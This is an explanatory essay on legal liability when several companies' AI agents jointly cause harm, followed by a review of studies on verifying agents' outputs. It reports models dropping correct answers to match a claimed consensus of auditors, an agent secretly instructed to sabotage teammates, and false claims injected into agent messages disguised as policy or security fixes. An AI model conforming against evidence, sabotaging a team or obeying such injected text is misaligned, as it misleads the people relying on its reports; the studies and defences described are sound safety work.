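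The employees' dispute matters less to an outsider, because a company generally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026) recounts a 2024 case about an Air Canada chatbot. The chatbot had told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, although the airline's policy required him to apply before travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the airline was not liable for what it said. The tribunal disagreed, finding that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and was responsible for the inaccurate information.

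The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so other courts don't have to follow it. But its conclusion is not unusual. IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) cites a Global Legal Insights report that found regulators and courts consistently hold human decision-makers ultimately responsible. That principle was enough to identify the defendant in the passenger's case because only one company was involved.

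### A harm with three developers

Suppose the catering company from the earlier examples uses a coordinating agent built by company X to plan school lunches. One pupil has a nut allergy. To find out whether an oat drink is safe, X's agent selects an allergen checker built by company Y, and Y's agent calls a label reader built by company Z. The ingredient list contains no nuts, but a separate panel on the carton warns that the drink may contain hazelnuts.

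| Agent | Output | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Z's label reader | "Ingredients: water, oats, salt. No nuts listed." | Correct, but omits the warning |
| Y's allergen checker | "This product is nut-free." | Claims more than the label reader reported |
| X's coordinator | Adds the drink to the pupil's lunch | Relies on the checker without looking at the carton |

The pupil drinks it, has a severe allergic reaction and spends two nights in hospital. No human chose Y or Z, and the caterer may not know that Y's and Z's agents took part.

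Anita Srinivasan, then a master's student in law, argued in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that current liability rules do not fit cases like this. The rules assume that a developer builds an AI system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. She writes that when one company's agent hands work to another's, the decision to combine them is made while the system is running, and no human authorised it.

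One of Srinivasan's examples is respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs committed by their employees. She argues that it requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authorisation breaks when agents delegate to one another across companies. Her version is stricter than the usual rule, which can make an employer liable for something an employee did without permission, or even against orders, as long as it was part of the job. A more basic obstacle is that the rule makes an employer answer for another person's wrong, and an AI agent is not legally a person. The pupil's family would do better to base its case on what the companies themselves did, such as how they tested the agents.

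### California bars one excuse

If the school is in California, the companies are subject to AB 316, a state law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. X therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that its agent chose Y's checker without being told to.

Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses this defence when three companies' systems interact, but it covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI alleged to have caused the harm, so X, Y, Z and the caterer could all lose it. The bigger limitation is that losing the defence doesn't make a company liable. AB 316 expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. X may still argue that Y's false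 answer caused the reaction, and Y may argue that Z left out the warning.

The family therefore needs a separate basis for its claim, and ordinary negligence is the most obvious. The family must show that a company owed the pupil a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. Y may have been careless to release a checker that labels a product nut-free based only on its ingredients. X may have been careless to let its agent rely on an unfamiliar checker when a wrong answer could endanger a child. The caterer could have required an employee to read the carton.

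Identifying the agent that made the mistake is not enough to establish negligence. Language models sometimes make mistakes even after careful testing, and a company that took reasonable care is not negligent just because its agent was wrong. Conversely, Z may have been careless even though its agent reported the ingredients correctly, if Z knew that customers would use the reader to check for allergens.

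The family could also claim that the software was a defective product. That claim does not require proof of carelessness, but American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Another difficulty is the component parts doctrine, which generally protects the maker of a sound component from liability for the finished product unless the maker took a substantial part in integrating the component. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes the components are fixed in advance. A court would have to decide whether X assembled a product from parts that it never specified and that its agent selected during the job.

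If the family proves negligence by several companies, California already has a rule for dividing the bill. Each negligent defendant is liable for all of the economic loss, such as hospital costs, but only for its own share of other harm, such as pain. Suppose that the hospital costs are $40,000, that a jury values the pain at $100,000, and that it divides the fault as follows:

| Defendant | Share of fault | Most the family can collect for hospital costs | Most it can collect for pain |
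|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 50% | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| X | 25% | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| The caterer | 15% | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Z | 10% | $40,000 | $10,000 |

The family can collect the hospital costs only once, but from any defendant it chooses. If Y is bankrupt, the family can still recover all $40,000 from X, plus $50,000 for pain from the other three together, but it loses the $50,000 that Y owed for pain. X can ask the other defendants to contribute to the hospital costs, but it bears part of the risk that one of them can't pay.

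### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes some of these doubts. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. The directive expressly defines software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

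The directive also requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that liability rules assume a single AI system. If X had designed its coordinator to request answers from other companies' agents, it could hardly argue that nobody expected those agents to send them.

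Whether Y's checker counts as a component of X's product depends on whether X had control over the connection. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it connects the component itself, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. The preamble adds that making a connection technically possible is not consent. X could argue that it only supported a common protocol, such as Agent2Agent. The family could reply that X's agent selected and called the checker, so X made the connection itself. No court has ruled on this, because the new rules do not yet apply.

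Y would gain little if its checker were not a component, because the checker would still be a product in its own right. X would gain more, since it would answer only for defects in its own software. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the family can claim the full amount from any one of them. Unlike California's rule for negligence, this joint liability covers compensation for pain, to the extent national law allows it.

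Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy that cause no other damage. The catering company could not use it to recover the £300 it overpaid for rice. A person whose data became visible to the wrong employees, as at Meta, would also need another basis for a claim.

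The EU's AI Act is mainly about preventing harm. It assigns duties to providers, which develop AI systems or put their own name on them, and to deployers, which use them for professional purposes. Here X, Y and Z would be providers and the caterer would be a deployer. The Act does not give the family a general right to compensation. However, breaking a mandatory safety rule can help prove that a product was defective under the directive.

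Srinivasan argues that when an agent calls another provider's tool during a job, liability is spread among several companies, none of which can see the whole chain of decisions. The Act covers suppliers to some extent, by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the companies that supply its components and tools. But planning school lunches is probably not a high-risk use, and it is hard to arrange a written agreement with a supplier that an agent selects seconds before using its tool.

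### The law has dealt with crowds before

Courts have long dealt with harm that has several causes, without first naming a single culprit. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire that a railway may have started merged with other fires and burned the plaintiff's property. The railway argued that the other fires would have destroyed the property anyway. The state supreme court held that the railway could still be liable if its fire was a material cause. Under Jiang and Naumov's strict definition, nobody would be responsible for the damage from two such fires.

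Courts have also helped claimants who could not tell which defendant had injured them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet struck his eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. Because both hunters had been negligent, the California Supreme Court required each to prove that the pellet was not his. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The same court held that the doctors and nurses in charge of him while he was unconscious could be called on to explain what had happened.

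The pupil's family is in a similar position to that patient, because the companies know far more about the agents than the family does. But neither case fully solves the family's problem. In *Summers*, the injured man had already proved that both hunters were careless, while the family may be able to prove this of only one company, whose mistake may not have been the one that caused the harm. The patient in *Ybarra* could find out who had been in the operating theatre, but the family may have no way to learn that Z exists.

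Contracts can settle other questions in advance. Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 told IT Brew that vendors may ask for indemnification, a promise that the customer will cover the vendor's losses if someone sues, and he advised customers to negotiate over it. X and the caterer could agree on who pays for allergen mistakes and who must buy insurance. Such a contract can't take away the claim of a pupil who never signed it, but it may save the companies years of argument over which of them ultimately pays.

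This works best if the companies know one another. If X's agent found Y's checker in an online directory, the only contract may be Y's standard terms, which are likely to favour Y. X could limit its agent to suppliers that have signed an agreement, but it would lose some of the flexibility that makes delegation between agents attractive. Those suppliers would also have to limit their own agents similarly, or Z could enter the chain without any agreement with X.

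Some experts think companies can manage AI agents with the methods they already have. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 25 per cent of an international panel disagreed that holding such systems accountable requires new management approaches. They warned that treating AI as exceptional could distract from holding people and organisations accountable. The panel was asked about management, not law, but the argument also applies to liability. Joint liability and contracts can handle three companies as readily as two, provided someone can establish what each contributed.

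### Proving what caused the harm

Another member of the panel, Yan Chow of the software company Automation Anywhere, told MIT Sloan Management Review that proving causation and fault becomes "incredibly difficult" with complex and opaque AI systems. Srinivasan makes the same point about handoffs between agents. Without a record of the instructions and data passed between them, a claimant can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing fault.

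The difficulty of the family's case depends on whom it sues. The case is clearest against the caterer, which served the drink, and the family may not need to know anything about the agents to argue that someone should have read the carton. X is one step further removed from the harm, though the caterer can at least identify it. To make a case against Z, the family needs evidence that Y's checker called the label reader, and only Y and Z may have it.

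The EU's directive would make this easier. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant presents a plausible case, and if the defendant refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, as long as the claimant shows they are likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. But a company can't disclose logs it never kept, and the family still has to know which company to ask. The European Commission also proposed easing the burden of proof in negligence claims about AI, but abandoned that plan in 2025.

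Srinivasan proposes mandatory records at every handoff and a verifiable identity for each agent, so that a claimant can connect an action to the developer responsible. She also wants legislators to choose a rule for dividing liability among companies whose agents combined without human authorisation, and suggests three possibilities. Her options need different amounts of evidence:

| Rule | What the family would receive | What somebody must prove |
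|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Full compensation from any liable company | That the company it sues is liable |
| Proportional fault | A share from each company | Each company's share of the fault |
| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer | Compensation from X, unless X rebuts the presumption | X must prove that another company was mainly responsible |

Proportional fault may look fairest to the companies, but it needs the most evidence and leaves the family with the loss if a company is bankrupt or can't be found. The presumption against X would give the family an obvious company to sue. It would also give X a reason to choose its suppliers carefully and keep records, which X would need to recover money from Y. But if Y had kept no useful records, X might have to pay for Y's mistake, even if X had chosen Y carefully.

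Even complete records would not show what would have happened if Z's label reader had included the warning. One way to estimate this is to add the warning to the reader's message and run Y's checker 20 more times. If the checker called the drink nut-free in 6 of those runs, the estimated chance that the warning would have prevented the mistake would be about 70 per cent. In an ordinary civil case, the family has to show that the omission more likely than not caused the reaction, so this result would support its claim against Z. If the checker called the drink nut-free in 12 runs, the figure would be 40 per cent, and the claim could fail even though the omission had made the reaction more likely.

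Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, and the companies would probably argue over how to set up the test. The test also has to use the version of the checker that was running on the day of the lunch, which Y may have replaced long before the case reaches court.

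## Independent verification: when a second agent catches the error

The pupil with the nut allergy would have been safe if a second agent, or a person, had read the warning on the carton before lunch. A reviewer can catch an error that one agent passes to another, but doesn't always. In several teams that had a reviewer, the outdated notice still reached every agent. An agent that knows what others have concluded may simply agree with them.

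*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The title refers to the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

### Colleagues who exist only in the prompt

Each model had to find the correct identification code (ID) in system logs by connecting three facts scattered among 500 tokens of irrelevant entries. The prompt began with a wrong ID, presented as an unverified first guess. Shehata and Li surrounded this task with texts from three benchmarks (GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge) but didn't use the benchmarks' own questions.

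The auditors existed only in the prompt, which told the model that one or more named auditors would evaluate its output and correct any errors. When there were two, three or five auditors, the prompt added that they had already agreed on the wrong ID. Shehata and Li reason that messages from real agents also reach a model as text, and that live conversations vary too much for a clean comparison. Describing the auditors in the prompt leaves out the reasons and evidence that a real agent might give.

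The table shows how often the models gave the right ID in five of the nine combinations of model and background text.

| Model and background text | No auditors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 76% |
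| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude almost never adopted the wrong ID, whatever the background text or the number of auditors.

Conformity explains most of the drop better than "cognitive loafing", the name Shehata and Li give it by analogy with people who make less effort in larger groups. If models also made less effort in larger groups, one auditor should have had some effect, and five should have had more than two. But one auditor changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations, and accuracy usually recovered somewhat with more than two. The sharp fall came with two auditors, when the prompt first included a claim that they agreed on the wrong ID, and Shehata and Li conclude that the expected consensus caused it. Because the number of auditors and the claim of consensus changed together, the experiment can't show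 that two is a critical number. A single auditor who endorsed the wrong ID might have had the same effect.

The exception is GPT-5.4 on the Multi-Challenge texts, where its score fell from 98 to 25 per cent with one auditor that had endorsed nothing. In about two-thirds of those runs, it neither gave the right ID nor adopted the wrong one, which may fairly be called "loafing".

Shehata and Li also wanted to know whether the models had worked out the right answer and then dropped it. A model from another company, which didn't know how many auditors there were, read each model's written reasoning and scored it from 1 to 5 for how many of the three facts it cited. The researchers divided the average score by 5 and subtracted the accuracy. For GPT-5.4 with SWE-bench texts and two auditors, this gives

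3.40 / 5 − 0.23 = 0.68 − 0.23 = 0.45

They take this as a sign that the model often derived the right ID but reported the wrong one to fit in with the group. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because reasoning that cites no facts still scores 1, which converts to 0.2. On a scale starting at zero, the first term would be 0.60 and the gap 0.37. The method also depends on how much reasoning a model writes down. With the GAIA texts and no auditors, GPT-5.4 found the right ID every time but scored only 1.07 for its reasoning.

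Shehata and Li's experiment shows that some models give up a correct answer when they learn the verdict of others first. A designer can prevent this by withholding the verdict. Shehata and Li infer that three or five reviewers can be worse than one, but their experiment doesn't test this because the auditors never reviewed anything.

### An unreliable cook

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), four live agents, all copies of GPT-5.4 mini, had three minutes to serve as many soups as they could in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. In most of the 720 runs, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30 per cent of the time. Its misbehaviour was deliberate, but its teammates faced much the same problem as they would with a careless agent.

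The researchers also varied how closely the other agents monitored one another. Under ordinary monitoring, the agents pointed out bottlenecks and asked the relevant teammate about them. Under strong monitoring, they also had to identify which agent was causing the trouble and tell it what to do.

| What the unreliable agent did | Teammates named it | They also said what was wrong, in the same message | Soups, ordinary monitoring | Soups, strong monitoring |
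|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised one job and did another | 90% | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Took over other agents' jobs | 88% | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Left ingredients in inconvenient places | 97% | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| No unreliable agent | | | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The teams nearly always noticed which agent was unreliable but often failed to work out what it was doing wrong. With misplaced ingredients, the cause lay several steps before the symptom, and in 64 of 90 runs the agents repeated the same request without adding information. They recovered best from broken promises. In nearly half of their corrections in those runs, an agent changed its own plan to cover the gap.

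Heo and colleagues conclude that a team recovers only when a single message both names the agent and describes the problem, but their evidence is thin. Runs with such a message averaged only 0.2 to 0.5 more soups than all the runs in which teammates named the agent, and teams that were doing well may have found it easier to write that kind of message.

The cost of false alarms is clearer. In teams with no unreliable agent, strong monitoring cut output by 37.5 per cent, because agents mistook ordinary delays for failures and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. Strong monitoring gained 2.1 soups when an agent misplaced ingredients and lost 3.0 when nothing was wrong. If those were the only two possibilities, it would pay only if the fault were present in more than

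3.0 / (3.0 + 2.1) ≈ 59 per cent

of runs. Elsewhere the paper gives different averages for ordinary monitoring, 4.7 soups with misplaced ingredients and 7.4 with no fault, so both the gain and the loss may be smaller.

### When two checkers miss the same error

Instead of asking every agent to watch every other, a developer can add a separate checker, or two. Suppose that each checker misses 20 per cent of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first misses 200. If the checkers fail independently, the second misses 20 per cent of those, and 40 errors get past both:

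0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

If the second instead misses 60 per cent of what the first missed, 120 errors get through:

0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

The second checker can still have an overall miss rate of 20 per cent if it misses only 80 of the 800 errors that the first one caught. Testing each checker separately would therefore not reveal the problem. A developer has to give both checkers the same errors and count how many they both miss.

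There is good evidence that models share blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent at random. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark two correct models as wrong.

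Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, their answers matched 60 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent assumed in the calculation is a different quantity, the rate at which the second checker fails when the first has failed.

If a checker works out its own answer and a program compares it with the first agent's, it matters both how often the checker is wrong on questions the first agent got wrong and how often their wrong answers match. Suppose the checker is wrong on 30 per cent of those questions, and the two wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time. Then 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 per cent, of the first agent's errors pass as agreement. In another 12 per cent, both are wrong but give different answers, so the program at least flags the disagreement.

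Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Shared errors also make models less reliable as judges, because a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

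Voting doesn't remove errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Weak models in the vote probably account for part of that shortfall, and a developer may not know in advance which model will be best. When most of the models share a misconception, someone has to check the answer against the law itself.

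### Checking the source

A checker that opens the original record depends less on its model's prior assumptions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review drafts that contained planted errors, with a tool that displayed one line of a company's financial statement at a time. Whenever the reviewer checked the figures, it caught every planted error. Nine lookups were enough to cover all the possible errors, whereas a checker with a thousand pages to search would have to decide where to look.

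For the oat milk, a checker that queried the database would have seen the count date and the note that the message left out. It still would not have known about the rice milk, because the database didn't record it either and only someone who opened the pallet could have found it.

A verifier can also help when each agent holds part of the information. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), adding a verifier to pairs of GPT-4o agents raised their success rate from 51 to 80 per cent. Three smaller models gained between 19 and 26 percentage points. These are old models, and newer ones make fewer mistakes for a verifier to catch.

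### Hiding the first answer

An agent that reads another agent's answer and reasoning before checking them may start from the same assumptions. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier study by Tsui found that models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they seemed to come from someone else. *Cross-Context Review* therefore proposes reviewing work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it.

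The strictest version also hides the answer and has the checker redo the whole task. This roughly doubles the work, and *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own agent system, warns that the second attempt can introduce a new chain of errors. In that system, a checker instead receives one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the result must meet. It doesn't see how the main agent reached the claim.

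A developer can combine the two approaches by turning the claim into a question. The system could ask the checker, "How much oat milk is in the north warehouse, and when did someone last count it?" instead of asking whether the warehouse holds 340 litres. A program would then compare the replies. The checker never sees the first answer, and it repeats only one query. If there are several checkers, each should answer before it learns what the others decided, because knowing this misled GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

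### Using a different model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. One model, the solver, produced answers, and another judged whether each was correct. The researchers measured the benefit as "verifier gain":

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

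This estimates the improvement if the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. Suppose the solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and compare two checkers:

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another family | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 54 / 66 = 82% | 22 points |
| The solver's own model | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 54 / 78 = 69% | 9 points |

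These numbers are invented, but the direction matches the results. Checkers from other families brought the largest gains, and models checking themselves brought the smallest. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written. This may be partly because newer models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers but in only 1 to 2 per cent of Llama 3's, so a second check by Qwen3 had less to add.

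Accurate models have been found to make similar mistakes even when different companies built them, but a model from another family can still share fewer of a solver's errors than a copy of the solver would.

The false alarms in the example, 6 right answers rejected out of 60, only lead to another attempt. They do more harm if the first agent changes a right answer in response. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own work detected errors at the highest rate but also rejected 35 per cent of correct answers, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. They needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family.

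Self-review did little damage because the agent mostly ignored the false alarms. It changed only 3 of the 18 correct answers that its reviewer had rejected, and all three became wrong. An agent that followed its reviewer's advice more readily would probably have lost more correct answers. The paper attributes the better targeting to the reviewer's capability, so the model from the other family may have done better because it was stronger.

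A model can still benefit from reviewing its own work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review helped GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, but not Claude Opus 4.7, probably because Claude had already checked more while writing. Claude took 86 seconds per task, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, and seems to have left fewer errors for a reviewer to catch. Some reviews made the code worse by replacing a correct rule with one that failed hidden tests.

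### Testing the result against the request

Checks at each handoff can all pass while the team delivers something the user didn't ask for. A final test compares the result with the original request. This is easiest for software, because a program can run the code and errors show up quickly. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues contrast software with legal work, which needs a qualified person's assessment, and with long-term plans, which may have no correct answer to compare against.

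Whoever writes the test should work from the request itself. Chen and colleagues' program missed violations when the orchestrator had extracted the requirements wrongly. A test can also miss an error because its data is wrong. At the catering company, a program could have compared the 300 litres of milk needed for the menus with the recorded stock and any new orders. That would have caught an ordering agent that didn't order milk when the stock was low, but it would have passed the plan that failed, because the stock record showed 340 litres.

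### Where an error would cost most

Checking everything is expensive and mostly confirms what was already right. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that when models rechecked steps in their own reasoning, the overwhelming majority of rechecks uncovered no error. That doesn't make a check worthless, since catching one expensive mistake can pay for many confirmations. A check is worth making if

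q · d · L > c + (1 − q) · f · F

where q is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the share of errors the check catches and L is the loss from an undetected error. On the other side, c is the cost of the check, f is the chance that it rejects a correct claim and F is the cost of such a false alarm.

Suppose 5 per cent of stock figures are wrong. A check costs £2, catches 80 per cent of the errors and rejects 10 per cent of correct figures, and each false alarm costs £20 of someone's time. The average cost per check is then 2 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 20, or £3.90, nearly half of it from false alarms. The average saving is 0.04 × L, where L is the cost of a wrong figure, so the check pays if L is more than £97.50. An error in a week's milk order for several schools would probably cost more than that, but an error in an order for a jar of paprika wouldn't.

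A second checker has fewer errors left to catch than the first. In the earlier example, adding one would reduce the share of missed errors from 20 to 4 per cent if the two checkers failed independently, but only to 12 per cent if they shared blind spots. That would halve the benefit, so a developer might do better to spend the money on checking the source itself.

The reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* roughly followed this logic. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, switching from checking nothing to checking everything near the break-even point. It rarely checked only some of the figures. But an agent in daily use doesn't know the error rate, and the formula's usefulness depends on how accurate the developer's estimates are.

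### One more party to blame

A checker also adds another party that can share responsibility for a failure. The stock agent's builders can say the checker should have caught the mistake, and the checker's builders can say the figure should have been right in the first place. Under Naumov and Tao's strict definition, giving the checker the power to stop an order can make one more agent responsible when a bad order goes through. Agents might also work less carefully if they expect a review. Shehata and Li's results with a single auditor suggest that most of the models they tested did not, but GPT-5.4's collapse with the Multi-Challenge texts shows that a developer can't rule it out.

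Assigning a named duty to check concentrates responsibility, as Thompson's proposal to name people in advance was meant to do. A company can require one checker to compare every stock figure with the count record before any order goes out, and name one person who answers for whether this happens. Two parties may then share responsibility for some failures, but that is better than having nobody responsible.

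The kitchen experiment partly supports this reply. When one agent took over other agents' jobs, its teammates at first adjusted their own roles, and they identified the culprit more clearly once they began restating who did what. Under strong monitoring, all the agents had the same duty to find someone at fault, and teams with no one at fault served fewer soups. Heo and colleagues didn't test teams where only one agent had that duty, so the argument for a single named checker rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

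A duty to check is fair only if the checker has the means to do it, including access to the source and the power to hold an order. Otherwise, the person who answers for the checker becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. Assigning the duty is also harder when the agents belong to several companies. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can impose controls on every agent only if it governs all of them. Company X can't require Z's label reader to report warnings unless X and Z have an agreement. But X can have its own agent read the carton if Y's message identifies which carton the claim is based on.

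## Message provenance: recording where each claim came from

X's agent can check the nut-free claim against the right carton only if the claim includes a record of its source. *From Spark to Fire*, the study in which an outdated notice spread through six agent frameworks, also tests a program that keeps such records and uses them to decide which claims one agent may pass to another.

### A checkpoint between agents

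The program that Xie and colleagues built reads every message before the recipient does and leaves the agents' layout unchanged. It keeps a "lineage graph", in which each node is a single claim with its source and time, and each link shows how one claim bears on another, for example by supporting or contradicting it. Some claims in the graph are confirmed and others are unverified. A new claim is unverified by default, whichever agent wrote it. For each message, the program takes these steps:

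1. Split: GPT-4o-mini breaks the message into single claims that someone could check separately.
2. Compare: a small model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares each claim with the confirmed ones.
3. Label: a claim that follows from the confirmed ones is green, and the program confirms it too. A claim that contradicts them is red, and the program blocks it. Any other claim is yellow, meaning uncertain.
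4. Verify: a low, balanced or strict policy determines which yellow claims the program looks up in a knowledge base. GPT-4o-mini then judges the evidence, and the claim becomes green, becomes red or stays yellow.
5. Return: if any claim is red, the program holds the whole message and sends it back to its author with the contrary evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of attempts, it removes the claims that are still red and forwards any that are still yellow with a high-risk tag.
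6. Record: the program enters the outcome for each claim in the graph.

The low policy looks nothing up and forwards yellow claims tagged as uncertain. The strict policy looks up every yellow claim. The balanced policy looks up only yellow claims from the most influential agents, such as agents that summarise others' work or make the final decision.

Take the version of the oat milk story in which a van removes 200 of the 340 litres at noon. Suppose the graph already contains two confirmed claims: the north warehouse has held 140 litres since noon, and the menus need 300. At 12.30 the coordinating agent, still working from the morning's figure, sends the ordering agent three sentences:

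| Claim in the message | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The north warehouse holds 340 litres of oat milk." | Red | Contradicts the confirmed 140 litres |
| "The menus need 300 litres." | Green | Repeats a confirmed claim |
| "Oat milk is covered this week." | Red or yellow | False, but the model has to compare 140 with 300 to notice |

The program returns the message with the figure of 140 litres. The coordinating agent rewrites it to report a shortage of 160 litres, and the ordering agent buys the milk.

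If nobody had recorded the van's visit, the first claim would have been yellow. The balanced and strict policies would both have looked it up, because the coordinating agent summarises other agents' work. The low policy would have let the claim through with a tag, which the ordering agent might have ignored. That policy also never confirms yellow claims, so it can reject only claims that contradict facts already in the graph. A company that started with an empty graph would therefore get only tags.

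### What the 89 per cent counts

Xie and colleagues tested the program on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, one framework for each layout. In each run they inserted one false claim into a message, either in plain words or disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. They compared the program with three other defences. Reflection had each agent review its own message before sending it. AGrail checked whole messages and replaced any that it judged unsafe with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checked whether the rules allowed one agent to hand over to the next.

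| Defence | Results without the false claim | Usable results without it | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Lineage graph, low policy | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, balanced policy | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, strict policy | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

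The token counts and times are averages for runs that produced a usable result without the false claim. AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the claim out of most results, but usually by stopping the team from finishing its work.

The paper's summary gives the program's success rate as at least 89 per cent across the three policies. The 89 per cent figure is the low policy's average over nine combinations of framework and type of claim. A run counted as a success if its final result was free of the false claim, even if the result was wrong in other ways. The worst combination was LangGraph with the claim presented as company policy, where the success rate was only 58.3 per cent under the low policy and 85 per cent under the strict one. When the claim was disguised as a security fix, LangGraph's success rate was 76.7 per cent under all three policies.

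Honest mistakes often resemble the plain claim more than the disguised ones. The low policy kept an average of 96.7 per cent of results free of the plain claim, but that claim seldom spread far even with no defence. The clearest gain was in MetaGPT, where the plain claim reached about 21 per cent of results without the program and 4 per cent with it. Most of the average benefit therefore comes from cases where the claim was disguised as an instruction, though honest mistakes can take that form too.

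To find out which parts of the program mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time under the strict policy. When the program did not split messages into claims, 40 per cent of results were clean, though this varied greatly between runs. Without the comparison and verification steps, 14.4 per cent were clean. When the program still labelled claims but no longer blocked or returned them, 3.1 per cent were clean, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence, so keeping a record and spotting false claims did almost nothing unless the program also stopped them. That version also used the most tokens of the three reduced versions.

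When the researchers fitted their model of spread to the LangGraph runs, the probability that an agent would adopt the error from one message fell from 0.42 to 0.07 under the low policy. The probability of dropping the error also fell, from 0.08 to zero. The researchers had expected the program to lower the first probability and raise the second. AutoGen showed the same pattern. The program seems to work mainly by keeping errors out, so it may help less when a team's agents have already adopted one.

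### Three reports or one

A record of origins also helps an agent judge how much evidence it has. Suppose the coordinating agent hears that the milk depot will close on Friday. It starts with even odds, and a report of this kind is four times likelier if the depot really will close than if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence:

odds afterwards = odds before × 4 = 1 × 4 = 4 to 1

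Suppose one agent's report of a closure raises the odds that it happened from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If three agents report the closure and the coordinating agent treats their reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by four each time and gets 64 to 1. But if two of the agents only copied the first, their reports add no evidence, and the odds should still be 4 to 1.

| Evidence | Odds of closure | Probability |
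|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three copies, treated as independent | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three copies, with a record of their common origin | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three copies with that record, plus one separate report of equal strength | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |

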